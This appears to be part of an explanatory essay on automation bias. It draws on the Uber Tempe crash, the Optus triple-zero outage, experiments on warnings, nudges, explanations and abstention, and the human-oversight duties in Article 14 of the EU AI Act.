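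When Uber tested driverless cars in Arizona, it relied on one person in each car, who had little to do. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the six seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Car's computer | Operator |
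|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause in braking | |
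| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The computer never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions. It therefore treated her as stationary or as travelling along a lane, although she was walking steadily towards the car's path.

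Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During the pause, the computer was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave her no alert. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the car was designed to slow gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. If it had immediately braked with the maximum force Uber allowed, it would have hit her at about 17. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30. The computer had lost more time in the four seconds before the pause, when it repeatedly failed to predict the woman's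 path.

The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman the car hit might have moved. In the simulations, its braking system avoided a collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. However, Volvo ran this test itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

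An attentive operator could probably have stopped. The woman was about 350 feet ahead when the radar first detected her, and nothing blocked the view. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly would have needed about 190 feet to stop. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

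The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She was streaming a show at the wheel, which broke a clear rule and is different from losing concentration after a long period of monitoring. But the automation made the rule easier to break without consequences. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

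Uber had also made such behaviour harder to catch. In autumn 2017, it removed the second person from its test cars so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed each operator, but managers rarely checked the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash.

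When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and monitored their attention in real time. It left Volvo's automatic braking system on, removed the pause before emergency braking, and programmed the computer to expect people to cross anywhere. It also lowered its top test speed from 45 miles per hour to 25. Uber reported that its new software braked in time to prevent the crash in a simulation. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different unusual case, because Uber had changed it in response to that crash.

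### The emergency calls that Optus did not connect

The failure in Tempe was apparent immediately. Newell reports in *Optus triple-0 failure* that the Australian telephone company Optus took about 13 hours to discover that it had stopped connecting many of its customers' emergency calls.

At about 12.30 a.m. on 18 September 2025, engineers from Optus's contractor, Nokia, started upgrading a firewall, a device that controls network traffic. They isolated it without rerouting its calls. Ordinary calls switched to a different route automatically, but calls to 000, the Australian emergency number, did not. Only 150 of 605 attempted emergency calls connected, according to figures from an independent review by Kerry Schott, reported by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society.

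Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) summarises the ten mistakes identified in the review commissioned by Optus's board. Nokia's engineers chose a procedure from 2022 that did not include rerouting the calls, and three reviewers failed to notice. The upgrade plan classified the work as having no impact. Both companies' systems raised alerts, but Nokia's engineers assumed theirs was a false alarm caused by the upgrade. Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the alert at Optus was related to the upgrade, but no one investigated further. The engineers who checked the upgrade afterwards did not notice that more calls were failing.

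Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total. Suppose a tenth of a company's emergency calls pass through one region's equipment and three-quarters of those calls start to fail. The national failure rate rises by only 7.5 percentage points, which may look like an ordinary fluctuation if the total number of calls is small. A separate graph for the region would make the failure obvious.

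A phone that cannot make an emergency call on its own network should switch to another company's, but only 66 of the 605 calls connected that way. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that the switch could take 40 to 60 seconds, and people in an emergency are unlikely to wait that long in silence.

An earlier safety measure may have made matters worse. Optus's network used to keep trying to connect an emergency call for 600 seconds, but Optus had cut this to 10 seconds because one model of phone had trouble calling again after a failed attempt. The review found no other significant difference between how Optus's network and other Australian networks handled emergency calls. Optus has since restored the 600-second setting.

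Optus also misjudged the scale of the failure after discovering it. According to the government's account in Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Optus reported a problem at 2:45 p.m. and said seven minutes later that it had fixed the fault and that up to ten calls had been affected. By midnight, the company knew of more than 600 affected callers. The review linked two deaths to the outage and the government linked three, but these links do not prove that an ambulance would have arrived in time to save those who died.

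An Optus outage in 2023 had also blocked emergency calls. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from the Department of Infrastructure's review of that outage, including one to appoint a "custodian" to oversee the whole emergency call service. The telecommunications regulator, ACMA, took Optus to court in July 2026 over the second outage, alleging that it had breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at more than A$250 million. On 11 September 2026, a 76-minute Optus fault disrupted some emergency calls, according to The Straits Times' *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage*.

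### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators know the outcome, which can make a warning seem clearer than it was. Schott's review called it "astounding" that engineers could overlook alerts because an upgrade was under way. Surfing Complexity replies that such alerts are often ambiguous and that the review did not examine why the engineers' decisions had made sense to them. The engineer who isolated the firewall had doubts about the procedure and was trying to be careful. Fifteen other firewall upgrades in the same programme had gone well.

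Some engineers had missed the meetings held to assess the work, so the blog goes too far in claiming that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow the process. Engineers should also spend a few minutes checking an alert that might concern emergency calls, even if it is probably false. But judging whether these engineers were unusually careless requires knowing how many alerts during earlier upgrades had been false and how often other engineers had investigated them.

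Most accident reports lack a similar comparison because investigators seldom study the times when people coped with a failure. Other airline crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice at high altitude and kept control. The Lion Air crew who recovered the day before the crash would have attracted little attention if the next flight had landed safely.

Accidents that automation prevents are even harder to count. When a pilot climbs after an automatic terrain warning and then lands normally, there is no crash to investigate. In testimony about the Tempe crash, the NTSB noted that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018 and that automated vehicles and collision-avoidance systems could greatly reduce such deaths. One death involving a test car is not enough to determine whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. That comparison requires mileage records such as Waymo's.

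Airline travel has become much safer over the long term. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that about one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, the risk was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower, even though that period includes both 737 MAX crashes. Computers took over much more of the flying between those periods, but automation was only one of several causes of the improvement. Accident investigations also contributed, because airlines and manufacturers corrected many of the faults that investigators found.

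## Experiments on remedies

Accident investigators often recommend better training or clearer warnings, but they seldom test whether these would have prevented the accident. Experimenters can compare how well people with and without a remedy handle wrong advice. They also need to measure the remedy's effect when the advice is right.

Suppose a machine is wrong in five cases out of 100, and a warning leads its users to correct three of those errors but also to replace ten right answers with wrong ones. The warning does more good than harm only if the errors it prevents are more than about 3.3 times as bad as the ones it causes.

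### Warnings and prompts to check

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 students to act as doctors and classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system labelled each of 60 images and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same mix of colours. Some students had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest had read nothing about its accuracy.

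On the ten images with wrong labels, the students who had read "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, those who had read "80% correct" 20%, and the uninformed students 29%. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors is better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. Users can know how often a system fails without knowing which answers to doubt. The uninformed students later estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they followed wrong advice most often.

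A second experiment, with 198 adults, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning reduced errors on the wrongly labelled images from about 30% to 17%. After the experimenters switched the AI off, people who had not seen the warning still made the AI's characteristic mistake about 27% of the time, compared with about 14% for those who had.

The warnings in these experiments did no visible harm, because all the groups did about equally well when the AI was right. But the task was so easy that people hardly needed an AI. In a third experiment, people who worked without one made fewer errors than people who had both the AI and the warning. Ignoring good advice may do much more harm when a doctor faces a difficult case.

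*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes a similar result from an experiment on choosing job applicants. People who knew the AI could be wrong checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but emphasising their responsibility for the decision made no significant difference.

A more specific prompt can point to the answers that most need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. They asked 72 physicians trained to use LLMs to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

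One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a *behavioural nudge*, which consisted of ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for the case, with a traffic light. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 rated each recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

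Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered physicians' scores in Qazi's earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The abstract gives one average for all six cases, so readers cannot separate the nudge's effect when ChatGPT was wrong from its effect when ChatGPT was right. If the nudge had no effect when the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong, or by about 20 if it lowered scores by five points when the advice was right.

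These possibilities have very different consequences outside the trial, where ChatGPT would be wrong less than half of the time. If an AI erred in 5% of cases, the first nudge would raise the average score by just under one point, while the second would lower it by almost four. The second might still be worth using if most of the AI's errors were in critical cases.

The traffic light also gave the physicians a second opinion from other models. The improvement may therefore have come from those models detecting bad advice, rather than from a prompt making physicians more careful. Researchers could test this by giving a third group a reminder to check the advice, without any rating.

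Other models may also spot an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one they would make themselves. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, so the light was not fully independent of the advice. Suppose ChatGPT is usually 85% accurate, and GPT-5.1 is completely confident in its own wrong answer. If the other two models make the same mistake and give ratings of 90%, the average is 93% and the light is orange. A hospital that adopted the system would have to pay for three extra ratings per question and keep false alarms rare enough that doctors take red lights seriously.

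### Explanations

Designers often have an AI explain its recommendations so that users can spot bad reasoning. But explanations can also persuade people of something false, as when a mechanic's fluent account of a fault convinces a driver to pay for an unnecessary repair.

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make people more willing to accept a system but often do not improve their decisions. In one experiment they review, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with coloured maps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the maps tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

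Changing the amount of detail in explanations does not reliably solve the problem. Other experiments in the review found that complex explanations overloaded people, while very simple ones left them especially vulnerable to wrong advice. Vicente and Matute also note that Vaccaro's analysis of 106 experiments found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

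Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined why explanations might backfire. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers made the AI wrong half of the time. About half of the participants also saw how the car's features had influenced the AI's answer. On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times, so the AI's advice made their answers slightly less accurate overall.

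People who felt they understood the AI trusted it more and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. In the researchers' statistical model, feeling that one understood the AI had an indirect effect of +0.43 on following wrong advice, through these two attitudes, and a direct effect of −0.26, for a total of +0.17. The negative direct effect suggests that understanding the AI also helped people reject some of its mistakes.

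Matschak and colleagues emphasise that they found no such mechanism for right advice, but the total effect on following right advice was also +0.17. So people who felt they understood the AI seem to have followed it more often whether it was right or wrong. That would help on average with an AI that is usually right, but would do harm in the kinds of case where the AI is usually wrong.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about explanations themselves. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but could not randomly assign trust, and people who already trusted the AI may have been more inclined to say they understood it. The correlation between receiving explanations and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could be due to chance with 200 participants. They also had little reason to worry about mispricing a car.

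An explanation is more likely to help if the user can quickly check it. An AI that warns of a drug allergy could show the doctor the line in the patient's record that prompted the warning. If the line is about another drug, the doctor can see the mistake in seconds. A doctor cannot check a cancer diagnosis this way from a map of the pixels that influenced it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

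One remedy is to withhold the AI's answer at first, so that people think for themselves instead of simply copying it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of doing this, which they called *cognitive forcing functions*. Some participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they asked. Others received it at once with a simple explanation or a statement of uncertainty.

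According to Romeo and Conti, participants who had to think first followed wrong advice significantly less often than those who received simple explanations. The two approaches worked about equally well when the AI was right. However, people preferred and trusted the simple explanations more, apparently because forced reflection took more mental effort. A company that chose its design based on users' preferences would probably choose the less safe one.

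Later experiments partly support this remedy. Agudo and colleagues found in 2024 that people were more likely to agree with a wrong AI if they saw its answer before forming their own. But Matschak's participants answered first and still abandoned some right answers.

Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found that doctors who saw the AI's answer first diagnosed more accurately than those who decided first, but wrong answers influenced them more. Those who decided first tended to cling to their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed, and some came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them. Deciding first is therefore most useful when the doctor is good at the critical cases that the AI gets wrong, and does little for a trainee whose first answer is a guess.

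Reading each scan before seeing the AI's answer also takes time. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day and spends an extra 30 seconds on each loses 50 minutes. Hospitals often buy such systems to save time, so they may be tempted to shorten the first reading until it is a formality. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that people relied more on the AI's answer when they had less time for the final decision, although they resisted this better on tasks that required more logical reasoning.

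Recording the first answer lets a hospital compare it with the final answer and the eventual diagnosis. The hospital can then count how often the AI leads its doctors to abandon right answers and how often it leads them to correct wrong ones.

### Practising with a machine that fails

An operator who has never seen a machine fail may not believe that it can. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures helps. Their 24 volunteers supervised a simulated industrial process using an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might.

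Volunteers who had seen the failures later checked significantly more of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, but this did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. The experiment had only 12 people in each group, so a drop from five people who followed wrong advice to one could still be due to chance.

Training with failures can also make people too skeptical of a system. Nourani and colleagues found in 2022 that people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors from over-reliance but underestimated what it could do. People who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Explanations made users more confident but did not correct these first impressions. Trainers could try to avoid both problems by mixing failures with successes and telling trainees how rare failures are in real use.

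It also matters which failures people practise in training. A pilot who has practised with a blank display may not be ready for a display that shows a plausible but false speed. Trainers can only reproduce failures they know about, and trainees may forget one afternoon's training during years in which the machine works.

### Machines that abstain when unsure

An automated system can also leave difficult cases to a person. Its designers choose a confidence threshold, and the system answers only when its confidence is above that threshold. A higher threshold reduces errors but also reduces *coverage*, the share of cases the system answers.

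Suppose a machine would make 50 errors if it answered all 1,000 cases. It would make 35 of them in the 100 cases where it is least confident, 12 in the next 300 and three in the remaining 600. A doctor handles any cases the machine doesn't answer, and would make 20 errors in those first 100 cases and 15 in the next 300.

| Cases the machine answers | Machine's errors | Doctor's errors | All errors |
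|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | – | 50 |
| 900 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 600 | 3 | 35 | 38 |

The machine's own error rate is lowest when it answers only 600 cases, but patients do better when it answers 900. A manufacturer that advertises an error rate of 0.5% should therefore also say how many cases its machine leaves to others. The doctor's workload quadruples between the second row and the third, which could raise their error rate.

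Abstention fails if the machine has high confidence in its wrong answers. Suppose ten of the 50 errors are missed heart attacks, all with high confidence. If the machine abstains in the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest, total errors fall from 50 to 35, but it still misses all ten heart attacks. The doctor never sees these ten cases and may check the machine's other answers less carefully, assuming it would have abstained if there were any doubt.

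Some evidence suggests that language models have this problem. The chatbots that missed psychiatric emergencies gave high confidence ratings every time. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange describes models whose confidence was as high for patients unlike any in their training as for textbook cases.

Lange and his colleagues developed a framework called BODHI to make models express uncertainty and ask for missing information. It raised one model's rate of asking appropriate clarifying questions from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. They have tested it only on written cases, and these rates do not measure whether the models' final advice was safer.

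Designers can also base referral on the stakes instead of the machine's confidence. A hospital could send every patient with chest pain to a doctor, even when the machine gives indigestion a high probability. This would catch the ten missed heart attacks if all ten patients reported chest pain. But doctors would also have to see every patient whose chest pain came from indigestion, and the rule would not help someone whose heart attack caused only nausea.

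### Backups, tests and safe states

With all of these remedies, someone still has to notice that the machine is wrong. Older engineering methods, including backups that act automatically, depend less on a person's attention.

Cars provide good evidence for automatic backups. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared crash rates for cars with and without collision-avoidance systems. Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, while cars that could also brake automatically had 50% fewer. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy safety equipment, but that does not easily explain the gap between the two systems.

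A backup also has to avoid failing for the same reason as the main system, which is harder to ensure for a diagnosis than for an electricity supply. A second language model may have learned from the same textbooks and websites as the first, and so may make the same mistakes. A blood test for heart damage, however, provides evidence independent of both models.

Regular testing clearly helps with equipment that can fail unnoticed while it waits to be used, as in the earlier battery example. A hospital could similarly run its diagnostic AI on the same set of old cases every week to detect whether a software update had made it worse. But the test would miss a fault that affects only patients unlike those in the set.

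When a fault appears, the simplest response is to put the system into a *safe state*, where it can do no harm. A lift's brakes hold it in place if the power fails, and railway engineers design signals to show red when a circuit breaks. Boeing's revised MCAS stays off if its two sensors disagree, which is safe because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. In these cases, stopping causes delay or extra work but rarely kills anyone.

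Some tasks, such as flying an aircraft or keeping a patient breathing, have no safe state in which the system can stop. A defibrillator or emergency telephone line that shuts down after detecting a fault still fails when someone needs it. A driverless car can usually stop safely, but not if it blocks a fire engine.

Handing the task to a person counts as a safe state only if someone competent is available in time. A diagnostic AI that abstains may be safe in a hospital with a specialist on duty but useless to someone alone at home. A chatbot could refer that person to hospital whenever its confidence is low, but if this happens too often, emergency departments will fill with people who do not need to be there.

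### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human supervision. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires designs that enable overseers to stay aware of it.

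These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as sorting emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, warnings reduced errors, but participants who were warned still made more errors than people working without AI. Flawed advice also misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on evaluating it. Allowing people to overrule a machine helps little if they don't realise it is wrong.

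Article 14's requirement for a way to halt the system in a safe state is better supported, but it helps only with tasks that have a safe state. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires two people to confirm a match. The second person may add little protection if both rely on the same machine, as Skitka's pairs of students did.

Vicente and Matute point out that current law does not define adequate supervision. Regulators could define it by results, measured with planted errors like those Yin and colleagues proposed. A company would report the share of planted errors its overseers caught and the number of correct answers they overruled. It would have to report critical cases separately and have a safeguard to prevent planted errors from reaching patients.
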